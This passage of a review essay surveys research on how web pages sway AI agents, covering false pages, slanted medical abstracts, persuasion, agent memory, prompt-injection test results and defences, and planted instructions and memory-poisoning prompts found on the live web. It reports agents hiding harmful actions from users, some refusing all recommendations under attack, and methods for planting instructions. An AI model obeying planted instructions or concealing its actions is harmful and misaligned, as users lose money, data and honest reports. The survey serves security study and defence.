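GPT-5.4 stopped searching sooner when the false page was present. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs in which it retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45% to 16%. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, together with the false page, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly. But stopping early doesn't fully explain the false answers. In two of the three search histories the researchers examined closely, the agent had already retrieved records that refuted the page and gave the false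 answer anyway.

GPT-5.4 often adopted a false answer even when the source was anonymous. Of the questions it had answered correctly without the false page, it switched to the false answer on 84% when the page was a trade review, 83% when it was an official audit report, and 54% when it was an anonymous forum post. The forum post also hedged its claim, so its wording may explain part of the drop.

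A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 correct answers to 28. More specific instructions, which distinguished summaries from underlying records, raised it to 64 or 67, but the researchers wrote them knowing what the trap was. Replacing one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer raised the score to 63. Much of the false page's advantage therefore came from being the only page that answered the question directly. People might take the same shortcut, especially when checking the records would take hours, but *DRNOISE* has no human baseline.

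### Slanted summaries of medical trials

A page can also mislead without stating anything false. Medical researchers sometimes "spin" a disappointing trial by emphasising a favourable secondary result or by calling a treatment "at least as effective" as its rival when it did no better. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how spin affects 22 models, using 30 pairs of abstracts from a 2014 experiment on cancer specialists. Each pair described a trial that had found no significant benefit on its main measure, once with spin and once without.

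The models rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to help patients. Their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the abstracts with spin. Among the clinicians and researchers in the 2014 experiment, the average difference was only 0.71 points. Every model showed a larger difference than this human average.

The models' response is partly reasonable, because removing spin sometimes changed which results the abstract reported. In one pair, the version with spin gave a favourable comparison for patients with mild abnormalities, while the neutral version gave the overall comparison, which showed no significant difference. GPT-4o mini rated the treatment 7 after reading the first and 3 after reading the second. A reader who has seen only the favourable numbers should be somewhat more optimistic. But spin affected the specialists in the 2014 experiment much less, even though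 they judged the same material.

The specialists' advantage probably came from knowing how researchers present weak results. They rated the trials in the slanted abstracts as less rigorous, though they rated the treatments as slightly more beneficial. The models had some of this knowledge but didn't reliably apply it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin correctly in 97% of abstracts, yet even the models that were good at spotting spin were more susceptible to it than the specialists. When Yun and colleagues had the models look for spin before rating the treatment, the average effect of spin fell from 3.38 points to 1.14.

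This is one of the clearer comparisons between models and people, but Yun and colleagues reused the 2014 human results instead of repeating the experiment, and all their models date from 2024 or earlier. They also tested 150 abstracts from other fields, including orthopaedics and emergency medicine, after GPT-4o had rewritten them without spin. The effect there was smaller, at 1.99 points, and there were no human readers to compare it with.

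### What "belief" can mean

These experiments define belief in different ways. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's stated belief (its answer when asked) from its behaviour (the action it chooses), and counts a change in either after the model has read something as a belief shift. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) measures a model's confidence in its answer, and found that conflicting evidence tended to lower it, though not significantly.

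Models' stated judgments don't reliably predict which passages or sources they favour. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing each passage was, and the ratings had little to do with which passages the models' answers agreed with. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model named one source but had significantly favoured the other when their claims conflicted. Compliance is a separate outcome from belief. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that classic persuasion principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% across 126,000 conversations with three models.

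If a page changes an agent's stated opinion, an experimenter still has to check whether the agent acts differently and whether any change lasts after the session ends.

### An argument unrelated to the task

Jeong and colleagues tested whether arguments affect an agent's later actions. Their agents first stated a position on a controversial claim. Some then read an argument for the opposite position, some had a neutral exchange of the same structure, and some received no added text. The first two groups then had to commit to a position and restate it in their own words. Finally, all the agents did an unrelated task, either researching a topic such as how to quit smoking or solving a hard coding problem. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, with five claims, five research topics and five coding problems.

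| Average per run | No added text | Neutral exchange | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research time, seconds | 83.1 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
| Searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding time, seconds | 21.4 | 51.0 | 25.2 |
| Code revisions | 6.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Size of each revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

Compared with the neutral exchange, the persuasive argument increased research time by 56% and the number of websites visited by 16%. It halved coding time and made revisions larger, but didn't change the number of revisions. These are the paper's headline results, and they depend heavily on the comparison. Compared with agents that received no added text, agents given the persuasive argument spent only about 15% longer on research and visited no more websites. On most measures, the neutral exchange moved the agents furthest from their usual behaviour.

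Other results count against persuasion as the cause. Research activity increased about as much when the argument failed to change the agent's stated position as when it succeeded. Agents with more easily persuaded personas did not reliably change more on any measure of their later work. Persuasive arguments had been associated with more searching, but when Jeong and colleagues skipped the argument and wrote a belief into the context just before the task, agents given the belief searched less, averaging 3.2 searches against 4.4 for agents given the opposite position.

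Jeong and colleagues nevertheless attribute the change in behaviour to persuasion rather than to context in general. Their data support only the weaker conclusion that an earlier conversation can change how an agent does an unrelated task. This still matters to users, because the agent may consult different sources and still produce a report that looks normal.

### Influence that lasts

A person's change of attitude can outlast the message that caused it, particularly if the person thought carefully about the message. A reader can forget where she read a claim and still hold the opinion she formed from it.

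Jeong and colleagues tested a short version of this by asking their agents eight unrelated questions before checking their positions again. With GPT-4.1 nano, 63–69% of trials ended in a changed position that persisted through the questions, depending on the persuasion tactic, compared with 52% of trials without any tactic. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 87% without a tactic and lower with every tactic tested. A position that changes this often without persuasion is hardly a settled attitude. The whole test also took place within one conversation.

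Reading a page doesn't change a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Once a session ends and its context is gone, the page can influence later sessions only through text the agent saved, unless a developer trains the model on the page. Agent memory, the notes or documents an agent stores and retrieves later, is therefore the closest counterpart to a person's lasting attitude.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect within single research tasks. Agents adopted the conclusion of false documents in 40.5% of reports when the documents entered at the start, compared with 85.5% when they entered just before the agent wrote its report. Later research evidently displaced much of the early material. Agents using WebThinker, a framework that compresses what they read into a document memory, adopted early falsehoods about half as often as agents using the other framework, DeerFlow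 (27.7% against 53.3%). But in some WebThinker runs with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the agent retrieved false evidence it had saved to this memory early on and used it in the final report.

Suppose an agent reads a seller's false claim that all of a certain brand's kettles are quiet, and saves the note "this brand is quiet". Six months later, its user asks for a kettle and the agent retrieves the note. The note doesn't include the source of the claim, and the original page may be gone. A person might have forgotten the claim by then, but the note is unchanged. The user can delete the note if her agent lets her see it, which no one can do with a person's attitude. The note also has no effect in sessions where the agent doesn't retrieve it.

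Franklin and colleagues cite deliberate attacks showing that corrupted memories can change what agents do later, but ordinary persuasion may work less well. A fair comparison would show the same misleading page to people and to agents with memory, then give both a related choice a month later.

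## Security tests with instructions planted in pages

A planted instruction can work regardless of what the agent believes. An agent comparing kettles might follow an instruction on a kettle page to forward its user's emails to a stranger. Developers, security firms and government institutes measure this risk by attacking agents in test environments.

### What the tests count

A tester gives an agent an ordinary task and plants an instruction in something the agent will read along the way. The tester decides beforehand which action counts as a successful attack, so that a program can check for it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 41 such scenarios for *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In one, a user asks the agent to check her urgent emails, and the planted instruction tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out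 of its summary to the user. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

The tester should also check whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack. Llama-3 looked like the safest model in the fake-papers experiment mostly because it rarely used its tools properly. A finished task can hide an attack, since a user who receives the summary they wanted has little reason to look for a missing email. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its answer was also judged to conceal it about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5.

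The usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts.

The measured success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues collected attacks in a public competition, where participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2%. Participants submitted only 67,634 of those attempts for judging, and dividing the successes by that number gives 12.8%.

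### From one attempt to a hundred

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the probability that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

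Measured rates usually climb more slowly than this. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks got through to Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula would give 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose half of them can't be broken and each attempt on the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts would break only 43% of the scenarios.

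The risk can vary widely between scenarios. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 3.7% of the attempts succeeded. All the successes were in 11 scenarios, where more than 40% of attempts succeeded. If the risk had been the same everywhere, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one success.

A hundred attempts can also be spread across a hundred visitors. If a user whose agent opens a malicious page once runs a 1% risk, the page's author can expect about 1,000 successes from 100,000 such visits.

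### Results for recent agents

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it resists prompt injection better than Opus 5. According to the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test reported there, but it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

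When Anthropic tested Opus 5 in a browser with "auto mode" on, its strongest set of safeguards, none of the 1,290 prompt injection attempts succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes this as a possible breakthrough, but notes that OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the zero. Even if 2.3% of similar scenarios were breakable, a sample of 129 would miss them all about one time in twenty. Anthropic describes the test as adaptive, meaning that attackers refine their attacks in response to a model's behaviour, but doesn't specify whether they could do this against auto mode. The browser test also didn't cover Anthropic's Cowork product with auto mode off, a configuration that still filters incoming text.

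A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time on Sonnet 5 and 29.7% of the time on the more powerful Mythos 5. Reasoning doesn't reliably help either. It raised the attack success rate on Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser, but lowered it from 17.4% to 7.0% in a coding test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that planted instructions written by GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra, which was released in early September. In another test, which OpenAI repeatedly revised to provoke bad behaviour, agents found a message board with instructions to do things such as disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

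OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so they may do better against it than against an unfamiliar attacker. The results for the three versions of GPT-5.6 are some evidence of this. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates for GPT-Red of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, so Luna was the most robust. But when Anthropic tested all three on attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan, Luna was the least robust. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol.

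Gray Swan collected those attacks in public competitions, which it ran with developers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI now report results on the attacks.

| Test | Model | Successful attacks | Could the attacker adapt? | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% of attempts | Yes, according to Anthropic | None |
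| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Opus 5 | 0% of attempts | Not specified for auto mode | Auto mode |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% within 15 attempts | No, fixed attacks | None |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% within 15 attempts | No, fixed attacks | On |
| OpenAI's GPT-Red | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% of attempts | Not specified | Not specified |
| Public competition | 13 older models | 0.5–8.5% of attempts | Yes | Models ran in mock environments, not in finished products |

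The two companies used different sets of attacks, so the table doesn't show that Astra is four times as easy to hijack as Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested on both sets, had attack success rates of 20.0% on one and 27.0% on the other. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the same set, and Astra's was a little under a third. This suggests that Opus 5 is harder to hijack, particularly as it had no safeguards on, but only a test with the same attacks could confirm it.

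In the public competition, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They saw the conversation leading up to the attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and saw each agent's response immediately. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Most of the models had reasoning switched off.

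The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 0.5% to 8.0%, depending on the test. It was 0.5% in the competition, where the attempts included every failed draft. It was 2.5% when the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, and 4.7% for the single strong attacks in The Decoder's report. Anthropic measured 8.0% without safeguards in a browser test where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment.

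Attack success also depends on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a coding environment, but that on a graphical interface the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% for 200 attempts. A good result for a coding agent is therefore weak evidence that a browsing agent is safe.

Academic benchmarks such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both from 2024, established the method, but fixed attacks go out of date quickly. Dziemian and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which adaptive attackers beat defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Anthropic has retired one older benchmark and OpenAI two, because recent models resist nearly all the attacks in them. Not every developer has published a replacement. VentureBeat compared safety documents in spring 2026 and found no injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models.

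### When every seller plants text

Most sellers want the agent to recommend their product, which is a milder aim than stealing data. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested whether page text could make two deployed search assistants, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity, do this. They published pages for invented products, planted text aimed at the assistant in some of the pages, and asked the assistants for a recommendation.

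When two comparable cameras competed without planted text, Bing always recommended both. Adding planted text to one camera's page made Bing recommend that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Since neither could be recommended more often than before, this difference came entirely from Bing recommending the other camera less often. When invented cameras competed with real ones, planted text raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm.

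Explicit instructions worked best on the search assistants, but text that just addressed the assistant and praised the product sometimes worked too. Nestaas and colleagues also tested plugins, which are tools that other companies offer to a chatbot. Wildly exaggerated claims made GPT-4 and Claude 3 choose a plugin more often, but ordinary praise didn't. Training an agent to ignore commands from third parties would therefore stop only some of these attacks.

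The researchers then had four products compete and varied how many of their pages contained planted text. Let R(plant, k) be a seller's recommendation rate if she plants text and k of her three rivals do too, and let R(abstain, k) be her rate if she doesn't. The results followed this pattern:

R(plant, k) > R(abstain, k) for every k, but R(plant, 3) < R(abstain, 0).

A seller gains by planting text whatever its rivals do, but if all four sellers do it, each gets fewer recommendations than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Users also lose, because Claude 3 Opus, running in Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks at once.

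Advertising to people can be similar, since rival shops may spend heavily on campaigns that cancel each other out. But a shopper who sees four loud camera advertisements will usually still buy a camera.

These rates were measured on assistants from early 2024, and Microsoft told the researchers that it was building further protections. The researchers also had to tell the assistants which site to search, because their pages ranked too low to appear otherwise. The finding about incentives will probably hold longer than the rates, because it depends only on planted text still having some effect.

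### Defences and their measured effects

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's rules first, then the user's request, then anything on a web page. This works very well against direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's rules. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, compared with 3.77% of its indirect attacks, which plant instructions in content the agent reads. Indirect attacks may be harder to resist because the agent can't disregard a page it needs for its task.

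Training has nevertheless made a large difference. In Anthropic's browser test, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. Neither model had safeguards on, so the improvement must have come from the model itself.

A filter inspects a page before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like a planted instruction. In Anthropic's coding test, filtering reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 with reasoning off from 17.4% to 4.1%. It helped less when the same model used a graphical interface with reasoning on. The rate fell only from 7.1% to 5.1%, and attackers broke eight of the 14 scenarios with filtering, compared with seven without it. The first safeguards for Anthropic's browser extension lowered the rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, but an improved set lowered it to 1.4%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*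 describes even a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk.

A filter of this kind looks for instructions, so it misses a seller's false claim that her loud kettle is quiet. Nestaas and colleagues discuss a different defence against false pages, in which separate models each read a portion of the search results and a final step combines their answers, so that no single page determines the outcome. This suits factual questions on which most pages agree. It is less clear how it would help an agent choose a kettle, because each seller recommends a different one.

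Developers can also limit the agent's actions. Auto mode combines the filter on incoming text with a second check that blocks dangerous actions. If each layer missed one attack in ten, and their misses were independent, only one in a hundred would get past both. But an attack that makes a harmful action look like part of the task might well fool both layers, so their misses may not be independent. For Opus 4.8, auto mode cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.08%, though Anthropic doesn't separate the two layers' contributions.

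A stricter version withholds permissions altogether. Anthropic considers agents most dangerous when they can both read private data and act on the user's behalf, so removing either ability should reduce the harm. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict agents' powers and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions, but didn't measure how well these designs work. Such limits protect the user's money and data more than the quality of the advice she gets, because an agent without permission to buy a kettle may still recommend a bad one.

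Finally, the agent can ask the user to confirm important actions. OpenAI tested this by giving agents a policy on when to stop and ask. Unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and those by Astra from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy didn't reduce Astra's leaks of private data, which stayed at a little over 4%. The difficulty in these tests came from ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, so they don't show how well the policy works against planted instructions. They also can't show how often a real user would approve a bad purchase.

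### How far the comparison with human fraud holds

Attacks on agents borrow many methods from social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money, information or access. Two of the most successful strategies in the public competition were telling the agent to stop doubting, which worked in 4.1% of attempts, and offering rewards or threatening punishment, which worked in 4.0%. The most successful, at 4.3%, was imitating the agent's own reasoning, which has no close equivalent in attacks on people. None of these rates is far above the 3.2% for all attempts, so no single strategy explains the attackers' successes.

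Companies guard against fraud by training staff, filtering their email, limiting what each person can spend and requiring a second signature on large payments. Each of these measures has a counterpart among the defences for agents, because any person or agent may eventually be fooled.

None of these tests gave people the same tasks and planted text, so they can't show whether an agent is easier to trick than its user would be.

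The comparison breaks down most clearly over rehearsal, because an attacker can practise on a copy of the model, which a fraudster can't do with the accountant. At the competition's success rate of 0.5%, finding a successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 would take about 200 attempts on average. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half generally worked again. So an attacker who has rehearsed has a chance of success on each visit closer to one in two than to one in 200.

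Those reruns kept the task and the surrounding material the same, whereas real users make different requests. Some attacks still work when the task and material change. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks can also transfer between models, mostly from stronger to weaker ones. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5.

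A new model version can make prepared attacks less effective. The collected attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Not knowing the setup is less of an obstacle with a consumer product, because an attacker can subscribe and practise on her own account, though the company that runs it might notice her.

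Developers can also train models on practice attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, rewarding it for successful attacks, and then used those attacks to train Astra. An improvement to a model reaches everyone who uses the new version, whereas a company has to teach each of its accountants to recognise a fraudulent invoice.

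## What has been found on the live web

In 2026, several companies searched real web pages for content that fraudsters and marketers had planted to influence AI agents. Unlike security testers, whom developers pay or invite to attack agents, these people act without an invitation.

### Planted instructions in a public archive

In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. Its researchers looked for phrases that often occur in prompt injections, had Gemini judge whether each passage fitted the page around it, and checked the remaining results by hand. Most of the early matches were harmless, because security blogs and research papers quote prompt injections to explain them. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, an article by the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, even starts with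 a harmless instruction of its own, a note asking AI agents not to follow the examples further down.

Many of the passages that Google kept were pranks, such as an invisible request that AI assistants change their tone. Some authors wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context. Others wanted assistants to promote their business over its rivals. Still others wanted agents to stay away, and one of them tried to lure agents to a second page that never finishes loading.

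The malicious passages were written to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer. Google found only a few attempts at theft, and the example it shows was a website author's own experiment. It thought the file-deleting command it examined was unlikely to succeed, and it saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year. But Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000. Some of it may also reflect changes in which pages the archive included.

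The security company Forcepoint published findings in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint found text meant to make agents with payment tools send money through PayPal or to a donation page. Forcepoint also found one widely copied passage that may have been a test of which AI systems would respond. According to Help Net Security, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across several sites as a sign of organised tools.

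A scan of Common Crawl, like Google's, can miss a lot. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, pages behind a login, and sites that opt out of crawling. A search for known phrases misses unusual ones, and cloaking can keep planted text out of the crawler's copy. Google's scan also looked only for instructions, not false claims.

The number of planted pages doesn't measure how much harm they do. A page does harm only if agents open it and obey it, and they are more likely to open one near the top of the search results.

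### Etsy listings before and after ChatGPT

A seller can also steer agents with wording that no filter would flag. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) define a mecha-nudge as a change that steers AI agents without making the page materially worse for people. For example, a seller might add the words "high customer satisfaction" to a listing. A shopper already looking at the reviews learns little from the phrase, but it may affect what her agent does. The seller's intentions don't matter under this definition, so copying a successful rival's wording can count too.

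To measure such changes, Frey and Ethayarajh ask how much easier it is to predict an agent's decision about a product after reading its listing. The usable information in one listing, in bits, is

log₂ [P(decision | listing) / P(decision | no listing)].

Suppose an agent selects a kettle. A predictor that hasn't read the listing gives that decision a 50% chance, and one that has read it gives 80%. The listing then provides log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, of usable information about the decision. With two equally common decisions, the maximum is 1 bit, reached when the predictor is certain and right. If the listing misleads the predictor, the score is negative. The measure depends on the reader, since an encrypted listing contains as much information as before but almost none that an ordinary reader can use.

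The researchers obtained more than six million listings from Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. About 1.06 million dated from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 5 million from after. The researchers used GPT-5-mini, as a stand-in for ChatGPT, to classify samples of the listings by whether they were special enough to show a shopper. They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict those classifications, separately for each period.

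The older listings contained an average of 0.645 bits of usable information, and the newer ones 0.788. This increase of 0.143 bits is 40% of the maximum possible increase of 0.355 bits. It means that the geometric average of the probabilities the predictor gave to GPT-5-mini's actual decisions rose from about 78% to 86%.

| Comparison | Change in usable information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Etsy listings, before and after ChatGPT | +0.143 |
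| The same, allowing for price, reviews, rating and discounts | +0.117 |
| Old Etsy listings, before and after GPT-5-mini rewrote them | +0.018 |
| Official drug labels, before and after ChatGPT | +0.003, not significant |
| Etsy listings, before and after ChatGPT, for human readers | −0.015, not significant |

Sellers' use of AI to write listings seems to explain little of the rise, even if AI-written text is easier for models to use. When GPT-5-mini rewrote the old listings to attract clicks and sales while keeping their facts, this produced only about an eighth of the observed rise (third row of the table). A commercial AI-text detector also classified fewer than 4% of the newer listings in a sample as mostly AI-written, and that share hardly varied with the amount of usable information.

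These tests make the rival explanation much less likely, but they don't eliminate it. A seller who drafts a listing with ChatGPT may add details that a faithful rewrite would not. The median listing grew from 123 words to 245, although the effect was almost unchanged after controlling for length. The detector flagged none of the old listings, so it rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing, but this doesn't show how often it misses AI drafts that a seller has edited.

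The timing also fits poorly with the idea that sellers were adapting to AI shoppers. Usable information was already 0.110 bits higher in the first half of 2023 than in the months just before ChatGPT's release, and 0.120 bits higher in the first half of 2025. Yet ChatGPT could not natively browse live listings until ChatGPT Search arrived in October 2024. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that sellers may have written for ChatGPT at first and lost interest when they realised that it relied on old training data. This would explain why the figure fell for a year and then recovered, but it assumes that many small sellers reacted to ChatGPT within months, before it could browse their listings.

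More usable information doesn't mean more recommendations. A listing that makes a product easy to reject scores as highly as one that makes it easy to select. To get equal numbers of both decisions, the researchers kept about 154,000 of 500,000 older listings but only 45,000 of 500,000 newer ones. If "select" was the rarer decision, which is likely because they asked for high selectivity, GPT-5-mini selected about 15% of the older listings and less than 5% of the newer ones. So the newer listings were probably less attractive to the agent on average, even though its decisions about them were easier to predict.

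Newer products whose listings had more usable information tended to do better. Among newer products that the agent would select, each additional bit of usable information went with 82% more customer reviews, a rough proxy for sales. The figure fell to 15.5% when the researchers compared products from the same seller and allowed for their age. Among older ones, an additional bit went with 25% fewer reviews. These are correlations, and Frey and Ethayarajh don't claim that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers meant to steer agents.

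The effect was largest for pet supplies and clothing, and close to zero for art and collectibles and for books, films and music. Frey and Ethayarajh point out that buyers of art and books are sensitive to the use of AI, which may discourage sellers from adapting their text to it.

To check whether people had lost anything, the researchers showed each participant ten older and ten newer listings. Participants said whether each product appealed to them and estimated how likely a well-informed stranger would be to guess their answer. The responses of the 525 people who passed a consistency check implied a change of −0.015 bits from older to newer listings (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014). Newer listings were therefore about as useful to people as older ones. But the human figure relies on people's guesses about their own predictability, whereas the machine figure comes from a trained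 predictor, so comparing their sizes directly is risky.

The researchers also removed single words from listings to see which ones mattered. Removing "scarce" from 75 listings lowered the predictor's estimate of the share of products the agent would select from 81% to 65%. This probably doesn't contradict the weak effect of low-stock notices in the mock shops, because "scarce" in a description of an antique more likely means that few exist, which is a reason to value it, than that the shop is about to run out.

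### Writing pages for AI answers

Generative engine optimisation is deliberate, whereas the Etsy sellers may not have been writing for machines. It is an attempt to get a product or a claim into the answer itself, while traditional search engine optimisation is an attempt to move a link up a list from which a person chooses. Google's scan found businesses attempting this with planted instructions. An automated marketing tool had apparently generated one elaborate example, so someone is probably selling this as a service.

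Evidence that it works is less consistent. In ACES, most honest rewrites of a product description made no significant difference. Journalists have had more dramatic results on the live web using false claims.

In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. According to *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, his account as reprinted by Namibian Sun, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, though they sometimes noted that it might be a joke. Anthropic's Claude did not present the ranking as true. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain adds that his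 site gets little traffic, so the page's popularity can't explain why the AI tools repeated its claims.

Germain had invented the championship, so the assistants could only have got it from him. That makes the test unusually clear evidence of cause, but it was also close to the easiest possible case for changing an AI system's answer, because no other page on the web discussed the subject. By contrast, a seller who claims to make the best kettle has to compete with every other page about kettles.

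In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) reports a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots and search engines questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Chatbots can usually find published rebuttals of well-known propaganda, which probably explains much of the difference from the hot dog case.

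Commercial subjects may lie in between. Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, which covers the BBC's follow-up, reports that the investigation found people using the same trick to dismiss health concerns about supplements and to influence what Google's AI told users about retirement finances. The search consultant Lily Ray told the BBC that Google used to offer ten links and leave users to do their own research, whereas an AI system gives one answer that is easy to accept. Ray advises companies on AI search, but the point about format holds regardless, since a false page that was once one result among ten can now supply the whole answer.

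Google has since changed its spam policy to prohibit attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to 24tv.ua's *AI-чатботи легко обманути*, and it can lower sites that break the rule in its results or remove them. Google describes the change as a clarification of what it was already doing. Researchers planted other invented facts even after the change.

In an earlier test, journalists gave ChatGPT's then-new search function web pages containing hidden commands or hidden claims, according to a copy of their report on the Nexa mailing list. When the hidden text told ChatGPT to give a favourable review, its review was always entirely positive, even if the visible page included negative reviews. Hidden fake reviews without any command also made ChatGPT's summary positive.

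Unreliable pages can mislead AI systems even when no one is targeting those systems. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026), a ProPublica reporter describes how Google's AI answers and a real company's fictional website almost led him to conclude that he had missed something major in a story. The phone numbers listed online for a supposedly multinational oil storage company also belonged to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. Elliott, a professional investigator, found this out, but a user who had sent an agent to do the research might have received only the agent's conclusion.

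### Recommendations planted in memory

Some companies try to influence an assistant's future answers as well as its current one. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a seller of security products and companies in health, finance and law.

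A website offers a button that promises an AI summary of the page. When the user clicks it, their own assistant opens with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, the saved note can affect its advice weeks later, when the user no longer remembers the button.

The click also bypasses the model's training to prioritize a user's requests over instructions in web pages, because this text reaches the model as the user's own message. To catch this, the model would have to detect that the request is an odd one for the user to make.

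Microsoft traced many of the prompts to free tools advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A company can therefore adopt the practice by installing a plugin, and its managers may think of it as ordinary marketing.

It is less clear whether the prompts worked. Microsoft says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are hypothetical. Microsoft sells an assistant, and its article includes search queries for security software that it also sells. The 50 prompts are good evidence that companies are trying this, but the article gives no figure for how many users' assistants saved a recommendation.

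### Scams aimed at agents

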